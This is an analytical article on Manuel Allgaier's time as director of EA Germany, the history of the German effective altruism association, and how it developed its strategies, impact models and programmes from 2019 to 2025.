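# Manuel Allgaier's directorship of EA Germany and the organisation's published strategies and reviews

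## What was EA Germany, and what did it mean to be its director?

Manuel Allgaier is an organiser in Berlin who worked full-time for the effective altruism (EA) movement from 2019 to 2022. Members of the movement use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, then act on them, mainly through their donations and careers. In his profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Allgaier lists his posts as Director of EA Berlin (2019-21), Director of EA Germany (2021-22) and event lead of the conference EAGxBerlin (2022). Before that, he studied environmental science, economics and IT, then worked in sustainability consulting and charity management. He now works on the website of AI Safety Berlin (aisafety.berlin), a network of Berliners in AI safety research, policy and field building.

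The name "EA Germany" has referred to two different things. In 2021-22 Allgaier used it for his grant-funded national work. Since 2022 it has been the English name of a registered association (e.V.), the German legal form for a club or non-profit whose members elect its board. That association already existed while Allgaier was director, under another name and with its own volunteer board. Someone who reads that he is a "former director of EA Germany" and then finds an EA Germany strategy will probably credit him with documents that other people wrote.

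### A gap in German community building

Volunteers run most EA groups in cities and universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation, runs the EA Forum and a series of conferences. It also supports local and student groups with advice, resources and funding, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*.

In 2018 CEA also began to pay some of the organisers. Its Community Building Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported in an early update. Glass (2019), in *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*, described the purpose: some community builders, as the movement calls people who organise its groups, wanted to move from volunteering to part-time or full-time paid work, and the grants let them. Allgaier's income as an organiser came from CEA. (The programme has since shrunk. CEA's current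 programme page invites only renewals from groups that already hold a grant, and in 2026, according to the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants*, CEA began moving the evaluation of grants to another body, EA Funds.)

Before EA Germany, the national organiser was the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity in Berlin. For 2018, it planned to assign the equivalent of three to four full-time staff to community building, with a budget of about 269,000 Swiss francs, 28% of its total. Its staff supported 32 local groups across the German-speaking countries, held meetings for their leaders and expected to organise another EAGx, a conference run by a local or national team with CEA's funding and support.

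The foundation then withdrew from community building. In *Our plans for 2019*, its co-directors, Torges and Vollmer, wrote that they wanted to concentrate on their core priorities, above all research on how to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. They were handing the community work over to CEA, the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN) and the local groups themselves. By July 2019, Glass reported, LEAN had also moved away from supporting organisers directly. This left the work to CEA, which operated from outside the country, and to the local groups, which needed support themselves.

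The 2019 business plan *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network focused on Community Building*, by a group of German organisers, described the practical problems caused by CEA's distance. CEA could fund a promising person or pay for a workshop, but the money had to go to somebody's private bank account, and there was no established way of handling more than an occasional reimbursement. The arrangement ended when the person with the account moved away. Each group could set up its own legal body and bank account, but few were big enough to make that worth the effort.

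### The association: founding, refusal, relaunch

A core team of seven, including Allgaier, produced the business plan. The team introduced him as a CEA grant recipient and an organiser of EA Berlin who wanted to run retreats and workshops and to professionalise career coaching. They proposed a national body with a shared website, shared bookkeeping, working groups and regular retreats.

They also estimated how far the movement could grow. The 2018 EA survey had found 185 engaged members in Germany. If Germany had matched the density of the United Kingdom or Norway, it would have had about 370 more. This estimate is rough because it depends on who filled in the survey and on two comparison countries where EA was already strong.

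In the plan, the team considered a less community-driven organisation, which they conceded might be quicker to set up and easier to control. They decided against it because they thought accountability to the community would keep the work aligned with what members wanted and help it last. A commenter from the EA Foundation was encouraging but warned them against offering too much too soon. In his experience, local groups often failed to use the tools they were given because organisers changed and enthusiasm faded.

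The organisation was founded on 5 October 2019 at a retreat in Cologne, under the name Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland e.V. (NEAD). *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* described a way of working borrowed from start-ups, "iterating quickly, failing fast", without adopting rigid structures too early. Membership had two levels. Ordinary "cooperative members" joined after two short conversations with experienced members and could give their views. Only "coordinators", who committed to concrete pieces of work, could vote in the general assembly.

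The founders were looking for money, but two days after the retreat the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that its bar for new grants had risen. CEA's staff expected to award only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants, across all countries, before the end of the year (*EA Community Building Grants*, 2019). They had raised less than they hoped and wanted larger reserves, and CEA was looking for a new chief executive. In January 2020 CEA refused the association a grant.

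Renewals did not count towards that limit, so organisers who already had a grant, as Allgaier did, were in a better position than new applicants. He later recalled that CEA approved every application he made between 2019 and 2022, for EA Berlin, EA Germany and EAGxBerlin. He and the association had started out in the same core team, but within a few months only Allgaier had a salary. This mattered because the planners had never expected to manage on spare time alone. A member of the core team had written, under the business plan, that the legal and organisational work really called for one or two people in at least part-time posts.

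In June 2020 the association relaunched as a member-run body, partly because Germany's economy and its EA groups are decentralised. Patrick Gruban, who became a co-director in 2022, made a similar point in an interview with Ozzie, *Patrick Gruban on Effective Altruism Germany*. He said that Berlin is the hub but many members live elsewhere, and that he was in Munich and his co-director in Hamburg. German universities also differ less in rank than those of some other countries, so student groups are spread out too. On this view, a national body run from one city would miss many of its members.

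### Twenty-five groups and one paid organiser

While it was reorganising, the association tried to learn more about the community it was meant to serve. Between February and May 2020, Ekaterina Ilin and Nils Oelfke interviewed the coordinators of every German local group the association knew of, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They had a prepared list of questions but let the conversations wander, so most interviews did not cover everything on it. Florian Jehn then counted by hand the topics and activities the coordinators had mentioned. The three published the results as *EA in Germany*. They thought their counts were probably too low, because the coordinators had not been asked for complete lists.

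They found 25 active groups. Most had five to ten active members, and nationwide there were about 150 active members and roughly 300 members in total. The oldest group dated from 2014, and most from 2017 or 2018. Six were unsure whether they would survive, usually because their most active members had left, often for a job. The stable groups tended to have at least one highly motivated person who kept the group together and was pleasant to spend time with.

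Germany had only one paid community builder. Ilin and colleagues named him as Manuel Allgaier, a CEA grantee "mostly responsible for the local group in Berlin".

Coordinators most often asked for contact with other groups and for some overall structure. The association had an interest in that answer, and its own volunteers conducted the interviews. But bias would not easily explain the six doubtful groups, and only about half of all groups reported any contact with CEA or the association. The need was probably real, although the interviews could not show that a national association was the best way to meet it.

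One of the practical tips was that talks on AI could draw about 80 people with a little advertising aimed at, for example, computer science students, while introductions to EA and talks on animal suffering drew far fewer. Eighty is more than half the number of active members the interviewers counted nationwide, but attendance is weak evidence of how many people came back. According to the write-up, such lessons might hold only for the group that had learned them. The topics that groups most often mentioned discussing were animal suffering and rationality, with eight groups each, rather than AI.

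In the interviews, the relaunched association's volunteers also opposed intervening in local groups without their consent. They urged organisers to join the association so that they could elect its board and hold it to account. It lacked volunteers willing to give about 20 hours a month. The number of groups grew slowly afterwards. The association still counted 25 local and university groups at the end of 2022, and EA Germany counted 29 in its report on 2024, with more than 300 people regularly active.

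### What "director" meant

The association's later leaders, Tegeler and Gruban (2023), describe the arrangement most clearly in *EA Germany's Strategy for 2023*. They write that the registered association had a volunteer board, and "in parallel, one person on a national CEA Community Building Grant" worked independently of it from 2020 to 2022. They do not name this person, but it was almost certainly Allgaier. He was the only paid community builder in the country in 2020, and he dates his CEA-funded national post to 2021-22. Gruban also told Ozzie that before the new leadership there had been only one full-time community builder, alongside a volunteer-run membership organisation.

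The sources give slightly different dates. Tegeler and Gruban date the national grant from 2020, while Allgaier says he was at EA Berlin until 2021 and at EA Germany only after that. The 2020 interview write-up supports him, since it ties him mainly to Berlin and gives 2021 as the end of that arrangement. But being "mostly responsible" for Berlin leaves room for some national work. CEA may have approved the grant late in 2020 for the following year, which would fit all three accounts, though this is a guess. The safer date for the start of his directorship is 2021.

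"Independently" is harder to interpret, because in 2020 the association described close collaboration with the grantee and strategy meetings every fortnight. Both descriptions can be true, since two bodies can meet every two weeks and still have separate budgets and lines of responsibility. The 2020 account also dates from the start of the period, and meetings may have become rarer after that. The later description comes from Tegeler and Gruban, who had not run the arrangement themselves. They took up their posts in September and November 2022, and although both had volunteered in local groups, neither had worked for an EA organisation before.

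When the association NEAD launched, it listed Allgaier as one of nine team members, describing him as "EA Berlin, CEA Grantee". The chairman of the board was Alexander Herwix, a doctoral candidate in Cologne. There is no evidence that Allgaier ever sat on the board or held any other office in the association. "Director" was the title of his grant-funded post, which was outside the association.

Effektiv Spenden, a donation platform, ran the movement's main German-language website, and the EA Foundation still ran the Facebook page, so the post did not bring control of these channels either. Gruban called the landscape "scattered". Allgaier has written of "the organization I was building", which suggests that he saw EA Germany as more than a job title, but the sources document only one full-time organiser with a national remit and funding from CEA.

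The two meanings of the name merged in 2022. In late 2021 the association had begun acting as an employer of record, formally employing people whose salaries came from someone else's grant, and had used its own CEA grant to hire a part-time operations associate. In May 2022 its members elected a new board, which decided to apply for three more grants, two of them for co-directors. The same year the association renamed itself Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland e.V., with EA Germany as its English name. From then on, a director of EA Germany worked for an association whose members could vote out its board, whereas Allgaier had depended on CEA to renew his grant and German members had no vote on whether he stayed.

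## What did Allgaier do in the role, and with what results?

Allgaier's work was mostly talking to people. Between 2019 and 2022 he coached members on their careers, introduced them to one another, advised local groups, held calls for community builders and kept a directory of them. He also ran events, the only part of his work with public numbers.

### One conversation at a time

Career coaching fitted the movement's purpose, since many members hope to do most of their good through their jobs, and a coach in Germany can know the local degrees and employers. The coordinators whom Ilin and colleagues interviewed in 2020 counted one-to-one career coaching among their big successes, though it is unclear from the write-up who did the coaching. Allgaier at least had a reputation for it. In early 2022 Arne Tillmann, who was about to start building up German student groups, planned a nationwide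 careers workshop. He wanted a professional adviser to open it and suggested Allgaier, 80,000 Hours (the movement's best-known careers organisation) or both.

Matching meant introducing two members who could help each other. Germany's community was scattered, so two people with the same interest might never attend the same meeting. Ilin and colleagues guessed that Germany had between 10 and 100 motivated people who belonged to no local group. In EA Survey figures that Tillmann quoted, 35.4% of respondents called personal contacts crucial to their involvement, and 29.2% said the same of local groups.

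The calls, directory and advice were for organisers, many of whom had little contact with other groups and had to work out alone how to advertise a talk or run a workshop. On a call they could compare notes, and in the directory they could find someone who had already solved the problem. Such help takes few resources, but a directory of volunteers goes out of date quickly when the volunteers keep leaving for jobs. The association was offering similar help at the time, including workshops for group leaders, shared software and bookkeeping, so an organiser whose group survived may have had help from both.

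Allgaier concentrated on the people who were already most engaged. He had limited time, as the EA Berlin grant that CEA renewed in 2020 funded a half-time post, although he describes his work in these years as full-time. The focus also made sense because a local group's survival often depended on one very motivated person, so keeping that person involved could benefit the whole group. Newcomers could already attend introductory talks, which were local groups' most common activity.

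The drawback of coaching very engaged people is that they are also the most likely to act without help. If someone would have applied for a job in AI safety anyway, the coaching changed little, even if they enjoyed it. Judging its effect would require knowing how many people Allgaier coached, what they did next and what they would have done otherwise. In early 2021 he was revising his strategy and promised an update by March, but neither that update nor any review of the work under his name appears to be public.

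For comparison, Tegeler and Gruban (2023) reported in *EA Germany's Mid-Year Update 2023* that the association's staff later counted about 160 career calls and meetings between January and June 2023. The association had the equivalent of four full-time employees and was deliberately collecting data, but Tegeler and Gruban still wrote that they could not be sure of the overall impact of its programmes.

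### The unconference and the conference that moved online

In August 2020 Allgaier and Carolin Basilowski organised an unconference, a gathering with almost no fixed programme, where participants propose and run the sessions. Fifty people came and rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average. Local groups had already praised the 2019 unconference in Germany, and coordinators valued such retreats because people who had spent a few days together stayed in touch.

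One participant later wrote that they first met effective altruists in person at the 2020 unconference. They had read some of 80,000 Hours' articles and felt that these were for somebody else, but they found the people at the event warm and not at all elitist. They thought they might have left the movement if they had gone to a polished professional conference first. This account is better evidence than a rating because it describes a decision to stay. But it is one person's memory, and people who went home unimpressed had less reason to write about the event.

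A team had also been preparing a much larger event for 2020, EAGxBerlin, but the pandemic made it impossible, so the organisers turned it into an online conference called EAGxVirtual. *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* (2020) describes it as a collaboration between EA Berlin, EA Leipzig, EA Hamburg, Effektiv Spenden and CEA, with EAGx organisers from many other countries taking part. Attendees paid what they wanted, from $5 upwards.

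It took place on 13 and 14 June and was the largest EA conference up to then. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) counted 1,424 attendees from 57 countries and 2,495 one-to-one meetings, against targets of 1,000 and 700. Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.44 out of 10 on average, up from 7.82 for CEA's first online conference that March. Half of survey respondents reported a minor change of plan, and over a third had changed their mind about something. A smaller proportion made an important new connection than at earlier events.

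Allgaier was running EA Berlin at the time, so he can claim some credit for this result. How much is unclear, because the organisers announced the conference under their groups' names rather than their own. It was also a global event, so its attendance of 1,424 is very weak evidence about Germany.

### EAGxBerlin 2022

The conference finally took place in Berlin on 16-18 September 2022, five years after the previous EAGxBerlin, with Allgaier as event lead. The organisers had rented the Urania, a venue for science events, and expected 500 to 1,000 people. The programme was entirely in English and in person, with talks, workshops, a careers fair and plenty of time for one-to-one meetings with recruiters, funders and possible collaborators. The Berlin community held a week of co-working and meetups on either side of the conference.

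About 900 people attended the event, by Allgaier's count, roughly as many as attended the main EA Global conference in London before the pandemic. They rated it 8.7 out of 10 on average. More than 400 of them were Germans, according to Tegeler and Gruban. At the event, the association's incoming leaders asked about 70 members what they wanted from a national organisation and collected 133 wishes and expectations.

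This was Allgaier's biggest event, but he ran it as event lead, a separately funded post. It therefore shows what he could organise but is weaker evidence of what he achieved as national director.

Allgaier has also said that he admitted some people to EA events even though he disliked them or felt unsure about them, because he thought a rejection needed at least a second organiser's review and, where possible, the applicant's side of the story.

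The ratings for all these events come from the organisers and measure participants' satisfaction, not whether they later changed jobs or donated more. The scores also vary little between events. The association's own 2023 retreats received between 8.6 and 9.2 out of ten, so nearly all events run by German organisers seem to score between 8 and 9.5. EAGxVirtual scored close to the usual level for an in-person conference even though fewer people made important connections there, and new contacts are what attendees usually say they value most.

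Allgaier read all the feedback on EAGxBerlin 2022 and described mixed reactions to a talk on investing by the co-founder of an investment company. Some attendees, especially those new to the subject, found it quite helpful, while others, including some with more expertise, were critical. If that pattern is common, a high average rating may also partly reflect how many beginners attended.

### A student organiser's view

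Tillmann wrote his plan for student groups shortly before the summer semester of 2022, late in Allgaier's tenure. He saw the community from the perspective of the people a national organiser was supposed to help. Allgaier had given him detailed comments on the draft, so he was not a complete outsider.

Allgaier described a large community with small local groups that often folded. Germany had the third-largest EA population in the world, yet none of its student groups had 30 active members. More than half of the local groups were student groups, and he put the average at about two and a half organisers per group. At best, a typical group had a core of four or five friends, while Oxford's student group had 18 people on its board alone. Very few senior effective altruists worked in Germany, so students had little choice if they wanted to talk to someone ten years ahead of them.

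The association's newsletter had about 270 subscribers, which Tillmann compared with the thousands he remembered for the group at Yale. The comparison is a little unfair to Germany, because a larger audience already subscribed to a separate German newsletter run by Effektiv Spenden. When Effektiv Spenden handed that newsletter over in late 2022, the association could write to more than 4,000 people.

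Tillmann did not blame the national organiser for any of this. He thought that German students make friends on their course rather than in clubs or halls of residence, and that EA asks people who have just sat exams to read even more, while political groups offer protests and parties. He also thought that German groups had asked for less funding than those in the United States and Britain. He noted that until a second, part-time community builder started shortly before he wrote, Germany had only Allgaier, who was mostly responsible for Berlin.

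If Berlin still took most of Allgaier's time, as that last remark suggests, the results of his work should show there. In 2023 he described Berlin's group as the seventh-largest city group in the movement, with hundreds of engaged members. Volunteers were running it by then, so it had continued after his salary ended. But the ranking is his own, and Berlin's size and appeal to young people from abroad would have helped any organiser.

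### Did the community grow?

Several people have counted the German community, using different methods. The figures for 2020 come from Ilin and colleagues' interviews, and the later figures on groups and organisers come from the association. The survey shares come from the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs for the whole movement. Allgaier's estimate of about 500 active members refers to some point in 2019-22, and the table shows it at the end of that period.

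| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local groups | 25 | about 25 | 27 | 29 |
| People | about 150 active, 300 in total | about 500 active (Allgaier) | over 300 regularly involved | over 300 regularly active |
| Community builders | – | about 50 | 50-70 | – |
| Germans among EA Survey respondents | 7.4% | 9.9% | – | 7.0% |

Germany's share of survey respondents rose by a third while Allgaier was in office, which looks like the most favourable result for him, though it may partly reflect who chose to respond. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* ranked Germany third, behind the United States and Britain, and it was still third in 2022. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, warned against reading growth or decline into the figures for individual cities, because local leaders who urge their members to respond can have a very large effect on them. An energetic national organiser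 could affect a country's figures in the same way. Germany's rise also fitted a wider pattern, as the share of respondents from continental Europe was growing.

Elsey and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2024* that the German share had fallen back to 7.0% by 2024, although 32% of respondents still came from Europe outside Britain, as in 2022. By then the association had hired several people to do what one person had done before. If the share fell while the paid staff grew, it is a poor measure of what they achieve, and Allgaier can take little credit for the earlier rise.

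The counts of people are even harder to compare. The 150 active members and the later figure of 500 probably describe different things, so the community may not have more than tripled. Ilin and colleagues counted active members of local groups. Allgaier meant the whole community that his organisation served, which would include people who worked at EA charities or came to conferences without belonging to a group. Even in 2020, adding inactive group members and the upper guess for people outside groups to the 150 would have given about 400. The association's later figure of over 300 covers people regularly involved in groups, so it should be compared with the 150, though "regularly involved" may be a looser standard than "active". There was probably some growth, but it is not known how much.

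The number of groups hardly changed, but this is a better result than it looks, because six groups were in doubt in 2020 and several paused their outreach during the pandemic. Without new groups or some rescues, the total could easily have fallen below 20. However, the net count doesn't show how many groups opened or closed, and there is no record of which ones Allgaier advised.

Others were also promoting effective altruism in Germany. Effektiv Spenden raised €18.86 million for effective charities in 2021. By early 2022, the volunteer Evander Hammer was organising a national introductory course for the third time. Jonathan Michel of the Bayreuth group ran a nationwide online introduction to EA in November 2020, which several local groups attended. A student who joined in 2021 might have come across any of these before speaking to Allgaier, and could reasonably have given each some of the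 credit.

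## What did the published strategies and reviews say, and who wrote them?

Allgaier wrote none of the association's published strategies and reviews. Its volunteer board wrote the first, a review of 2020 released around the turn of the year, and later staff wrote the rest.

### The board's review of 2020

Allgaier gave the board feedback on its review. The board mainly wanted to support local groups and planned a first set of German career guides with CEA and 80,000 Hours. Events were a low priority. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that other people, including Allgaier with his unconference, were already organising large gatherings, and that a small team could run a single event without a national body. The association thought it was better at long-term coordination between larger groups of people.

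The board also argued for a broader audience than the "promising future leaders" it said CEA was looking for. CEA (2020) described its aim more broadly than the board did, as a community of "students and professionals acting on EA principles", although it planned to focus recruitment on student groups.

The same reader doubted that members would hold a board to account. In his experience, people in local groups avoided criticising friends. He also mentioned Amnesty International, where oversight by members had not prevented a leadership crisis. The reply was that the association was still debating the question and should give its readers a proper list of pros and cons.

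### New staff and a new strategy

The association's first employee was an operations associate in late 2021, probably Christiane Ranke, who was still announcing its events in March 2026. Sarah Tegeler and Patrick Gruban joined as co-directors in autumn 2022. Tegeler had worked for cultural and social foundations. Gruban had run software and textile businesses for more than 25 years, helped organise the Munich group and written donation software for Effektiv Spenden. A project manager joined in January 2023, and by September the association had five employees, some part-time.

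The co-directors' first big task was the strategy for 2023. They asked people in the German community, and others who knew it well, what they expected from a national body. They spoke to 40 and got written answers from another 24. Requests included a professional point of contact, help for local groups, career advice specific to Germany, retreats, outreach to schools and universities, translated books and co-working spaces. Tegeler and Gruban could not do all of this with four people, so they needed a way to choose.

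They divided the work into three routes to impact:

- **Direct guidance** meant leading people from their first contact with EA to a career change, a donation or volunteering. The main programmes were an introductory course, career conversations, the German website and newsletter, and a yearly EAGxBerlin.
- **Indirect guidance** meant helping local community builders do the same, through monthly calls, individual conversations, retreats and German-language materials.
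- **Efficiency services** saved committed members time and money. The association would act as employer of record for people on grants and offer local groups fiscal sponsorship, which means receiving and administering money for a group that has no legal body of its own.

Tegeler and Gruban expected indirect guidance to grow most easily, because a retreat or career call takes more staff time with every extra participant, while about 50 volunteer organisers could each bring in and look after new people. They also saw local groups as the bottleneck, since organisers changed often and newcomers needed somebody who knew the ideas well and made them feel welcome. They assumed that the German community should grow, but wrote that they might drop this assumption once they could measure impact better.

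Tegeler and Gruban also acknowledged a more basic doubt, quoting the title of a recent unpublished document by a co-founder of the EA Foundation, "EA national groups are a solution in search of a problem". They did not claim to have an answer. A national group that gets into the newspapers and wins a new donor has a result to show. Its contribution is much harder to identify if it advises an organiser in Heidelberg, who then runs a group where a student meets someone who tells her about a job years later.

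### How do you estimate the value of a retreat?

Tegeler and Gruban borrowed an idea from marketing called multi-touch attribution. Most people come across EA several times before they do anything about it, so someone who has changed career can look back and divide the credit among the book, the local group, the conference and so on. The estimated impact of a programme is then a product of four factors:

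people reached × share who stay until they act × weight of the programme in their decision × value of the action

(Tegeler and Gruban listed the drop-off rate, the share who leave, as a factor. The multiplication only makes sense with the share who stay.)

The numbers below are invented, to show how the estimate works.

| | Weekend retreat | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 40 | 4,000 |
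| Share who stay until they act | 10% | 0.5% |
| Weight in their decision | 15% | 2% |
| Value of the action | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Estimated impact | €30,000 | €20,000 |

The retreat has the higher estimate if the newsletter's weight is 2%, but at 4% the newsletter's estimate rises to €40,000 and exceeds the retreat's. Nobody can reliably tell whether a newsletter deserved 2% or 4% of the credit for a decision somebody made three years ago. Tegeler and Gruban acknowledged that people's own accounts of what influenced them are probably biased.

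The other factors are also hard to measure. The association can easily count people at a retreat, but not people who half-read an article. To know what share of newcomers stay, it would have to follow each year's group long enough to see who acts, and it had only just started. It would also miss people who read a book, took an important job and never told anyone in the community.

The value of the action is the hardest to estimate because the possible values vary so widely. In April 2022, CEA's groups team roughly valued a Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities, at $70,000. It valued a career devoted to the long-term future at $18 million and other high-impact careers at $1.8 million. On these figures, one long-term career is worth about 257 pledges, so the estimate for a retreat depends almost entirely on whether one participant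 in forty takes such a job. Tegeler and Gruban noted that the career figures would be much lower by 2023 because donors had less money for such work. Because the estimates depend so much on donors' budgets, they are a poor basis for a five-year plan.

By March 2023 they had simplified the model. In their follow-up post, Tegeler and Gruban multiplied the number of participants by their average "impact potential", meaning the most good they could do in a lifetime, and by the change in their likelihood of reaching it:

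n × i × (p₂ − p₁)

Dividing an activity's result by the resources it uses lets a group compare two activities without exact values for everything. For example, suppose a local group can run a session that takes ten hours to prepare or one that takes an hour. The participants are the same, so n and i cancel out. If the long session raises their likelihood from 10% to 15% and the short one raises it from 10% to 10.5%, the long session produces ten times the increase for ten times the work, so the two are equally good.

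The simpler version of the formula compares the same people before and after the programme, so it counts any change that would have happened anyway as an effect of the programme. The co-directors partly admitted this, writing that ideally one would compare two similar groups, only one of which had taken part. The formula also leaves out possible harm.

Readers objected mostly to the average, i. One of them imagined a fundraiser that reaches 90 students and 10 parents. If the organisers assume everyone is a typical student who gives $10, they expect $800. If the few parents who donate give $100 each, the true figure is $1,120, even though parents are half as likely to be persuaded. When a few people account for most of the good, an average guessed from the typical participant will be too low. The reader suggested a fix, which is to estimate each type of participant separately and add up the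 results.

Another reader's criticism is harder to address. He thought community builders should not try to predict anyone's potential, because they would do it badly, seem arrogant and make ordinary members feel inadequate. Leading EA organisations had, after all, failed to foresee the enormous harm done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's main donors. A third reader disliked being spoken of in marketing language: "I want to be enabled, not persuaded." Someone replied that EA conferences, retreats and career advisers had always turned some people away. That is true, but turning somebody away from a full retreat is different from giving them a low number in a formula. The association returned to this problem two years later.

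### "Fairly generic"

A reader called Konstantin made the sharpest comment on the 2023 strategy itself. He found it sound but "fairly generic, so hard to criticize", and thought it focused too much on solid structures and legal security for a small community with so much room to grow. He wanted ambition and concrete projects: Berlin as a hub for people working full-time on EA causes, more contact with senior people abroad, outreach to students on national scholarships, and AI alignment camps.

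The strategy gives him some support. Tegeler and Gruban listed risks and scored each by likelihood and impact. They gave the highest score, 10 out of 25, to the dissolution of the association, and an 8 to a failure to increase its impact. They also chose not to list the experimental programmes they had in mind, to avoid confusion, so a reader could not tell what they would do beyond continuing existing services.

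Tegeler replied that the association was hiring a paid organiser for Berlin (it never filled the post) and would choose between the other ideas once it had usable measures of impact. Konstantin also thought 50 to 100 hours would have been enough for the strategy, on which the co-directors had spent about 200. Gruban agreed that more time would have added little, but pointed out that the co-directors had also got to know each other and the people they were supposed to serve in those weeks. Konstantin found this sensible.

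The association later took on work similar to projects on his list. It handled the money for an AI safety camp, designed a programme for scholarship holders and, in 2026, shifted its focus towards Berlin. It is unknown whether anybody had his comment in mind.

### What the programmes achieved

In 2023, more than 1,000 people took part in the association's events and programmes. The introductory course drew over 100 applications in its best round, and around 60% of participants completed it. Volunteers ran three retreats in January for a total of 155 people. A members' retreat in June, with 25 participants, led to twelve launched or planned initiatives, including a new university group in Berlin.

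Two months after a retreat for community builders in March, the team asked the 27 participants what had changed, and fourteen answered. One had started helping to run the national introductory course, another felt inspired to donate more, and a third had found a way to enjoy meetings more. These benefits are real but modest, and the thirteen who did not answer may well have had less to report.

In its report on 2023, EA Germany quoted Fabian Schimpf, who had left his job to research AI alignment on a grant. He estimated that the employer-of-record service had saved him a month of work on tax, health insurance and similar matters, and was not sure he would have made this change without it. Carolin Basilowski, who had organised the 2020 unconference with Allgaier, led the team for EAGxBerlin 2023 and then got an operations job at Training for Good, another EA organisation. She wrote that she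 would have applied anyway, but doubted that she would have been accepted without the conference on her CV.

Basilowski's case shows why the credit is hard to divide. She said her earlier retreats were planned in far less detail than the conference, so by her account the job at the association mattered most. But if she would not have got that job without the earlier events, some of the credit belongs to Allgaier's period, and no survey of the association's own programmes would show it.

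EA Germany had less capacity in 2024, with four employees filling the equivalent of 2.7 full-time posts. The communications manager was ill all year, and one co-director cut their hours in August. Tegeler and Gruban also cited limited funding, the difficulty of finding communications staff, and a lack of high-impact opportunities for the association's general work.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
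| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 4 | 2.7 |
| Applications to the introductory course | over 100 in the best round | 40-45 per round |
| Community builders on each monthly call | 10-20 | about 9 |
| Grantees employed for other funders | 13 by September | 12 |
| Groups and projects under fiscal sponsorship | 3 by September | 9 |

Applications and calls, which depended on attracting people, shrank, while the administrative services held steady or grew. Tegeler and Gruban had thought the value of those administrative services was the easiest to estimate, since a grantee can say roughly how many hours of paperwork they avoided.

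Most experiments in 2024 achieved little. The team listed volunteer roles with an application form, but none of the six applicants took one on. Fifteen other people took on roles after a personal message or conversation, writing career guides, organising retreats or helping with the newsletter. Free advertising from Google brought no early results, and a media campaign produced two podcast appearances, a guest article and a few conversations. Tegeler and Gruban concluded that they had tried too many things at once and done them less well than they could have. To their credit, they published this and offered to share their notes with anyone who wanted to try again.

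### AI safety

The association's largest plan for 2024 had been to expand into AI safety. Effektiv Spenden already handled donations in Germany, so the team thought it could add most by helping people change careers, and it expected a few individuals to account for most of the impact. It reasoned that experienced professionals were needed quickly if transformative AI might arrive within years, but that there was time to interest students and let them choose a cause if it was further off. The team found both timelines credible and wanted to put some resources into each approach.

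It planned a German website on AI safety, a course, events, and visits to universities and companies to find people whom AI safety organisations could hire directly. It would run these without the EA name, and most had a target. For the course, at least 15 people had to finish and rate it above eight out of ten. The website had to lead to useful conversations with five promising people. Unlike the impact formula, these targets are easy to check, but they count participants rather than the good those people go on to do.

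The team looked into these programmes but found no good fit for any of them, and none started. A planned course for people interested in policy careers did not start either. The association's contribution to AI safety was administrative. It employed Max Räuker, who had a grant to build up the field of AI governance, and it was the fiscal sponsor of ML4Good Germany.

ML4Good runs free ten-day camps for people with some coding experience who want to work on AI safety. ML4G Germany (2023) announced a German camp for August 2023, with advanced training in deep learning and an introduction to the risks of AI. ML4Good (2024) advertised the next one, in September 2024, with pair programming, expert talks, discussions of the research literature and career advice. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of €53,000 to the association for the 2024 camp. Good Ventures' *Effective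 Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)* dates the grant to May of that year. In *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* (2024), one participant counted 25 participants, five teaching assistants and three organisers in a large house in the countryside. The participant was impressed by how varied the group was, from students to serial entrepreneurs. If the grant covered all the costs, the camp cost about €2,100 per participant.

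The organisers designed and taught the camp, so they should get most of the credit. But a grant needs a legal recipient, and the association's founders had wanted a national body partly to fill that role.

### A smaller, more committed network

Gruban left at the end of 2024 to concentrate on Successif, where he was already chief operating officer, and on other international projects. Tegeler (2025) wrote *EA Germany's Strategy for 2025* alone, and returned to the old question of what a national group is for. CEA can run a programme once for many countries. A local group meets regularly, so its members come to trust each other. The association could do neither, because it worked in only one country and its members were spread across that country.

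Tegeler proposed that the association stop duplicating CEA's work. CEA would run the introductory course, while the association advertised it in Germany and helped participants form in-person groups. CEA would also take over most support for local groups. In her experience, groups with a concrete question usually needed one call to settle it, and groups without a question, especially stable city groups, got little out of talking to her team. The last retreat for community builders had drawn only 16 people, most of them already experienced. She proposed sending promising organisers to CEA's international retreat, where they would meet more ambitious people, and opening the monthly call to the rest of Europe.

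A reader called gergo asked whether CEA's mentoring programme for organisers was limited to university groups. Tegeler confirmed that it focused on them, though CEA had tried one round with city groups. She said that many German groups were a mix of the two and that her team would still advise any group that didn't qualify. The handover therefore left some city groups with less regular contact and nothing to replace it.

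The other half of the strategy was to be more selective. Tegeler wanted "a focused community of (fewer) committed people" whom the staff could support individually. The association would set a higher bar for volunteers and participants and follow up more often with those who seemed promising. In 2024 it had received 99 requests for a half-hour conversation and held 77. The staff had found they could do little for people who had not yet taken a step such as donating, had not begun to plan a career and had no clear question. They would now email such people suggestions instead.

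To find new people, Tegeler planned a weekend seminar for students on scholarships from the Begabtenförderwerke, the German foundations that support gifted students. The reason, as she and Gruban had explained the previous November, was that people with certain achievements had been several times more likely to change their career plans after programmes that others had run in Germany. That is a sensible place to start, but the pattern doesn't show that a seminar causes the change. Ambitious students often change their plans, and some would have ended up in an important job without a seminar.

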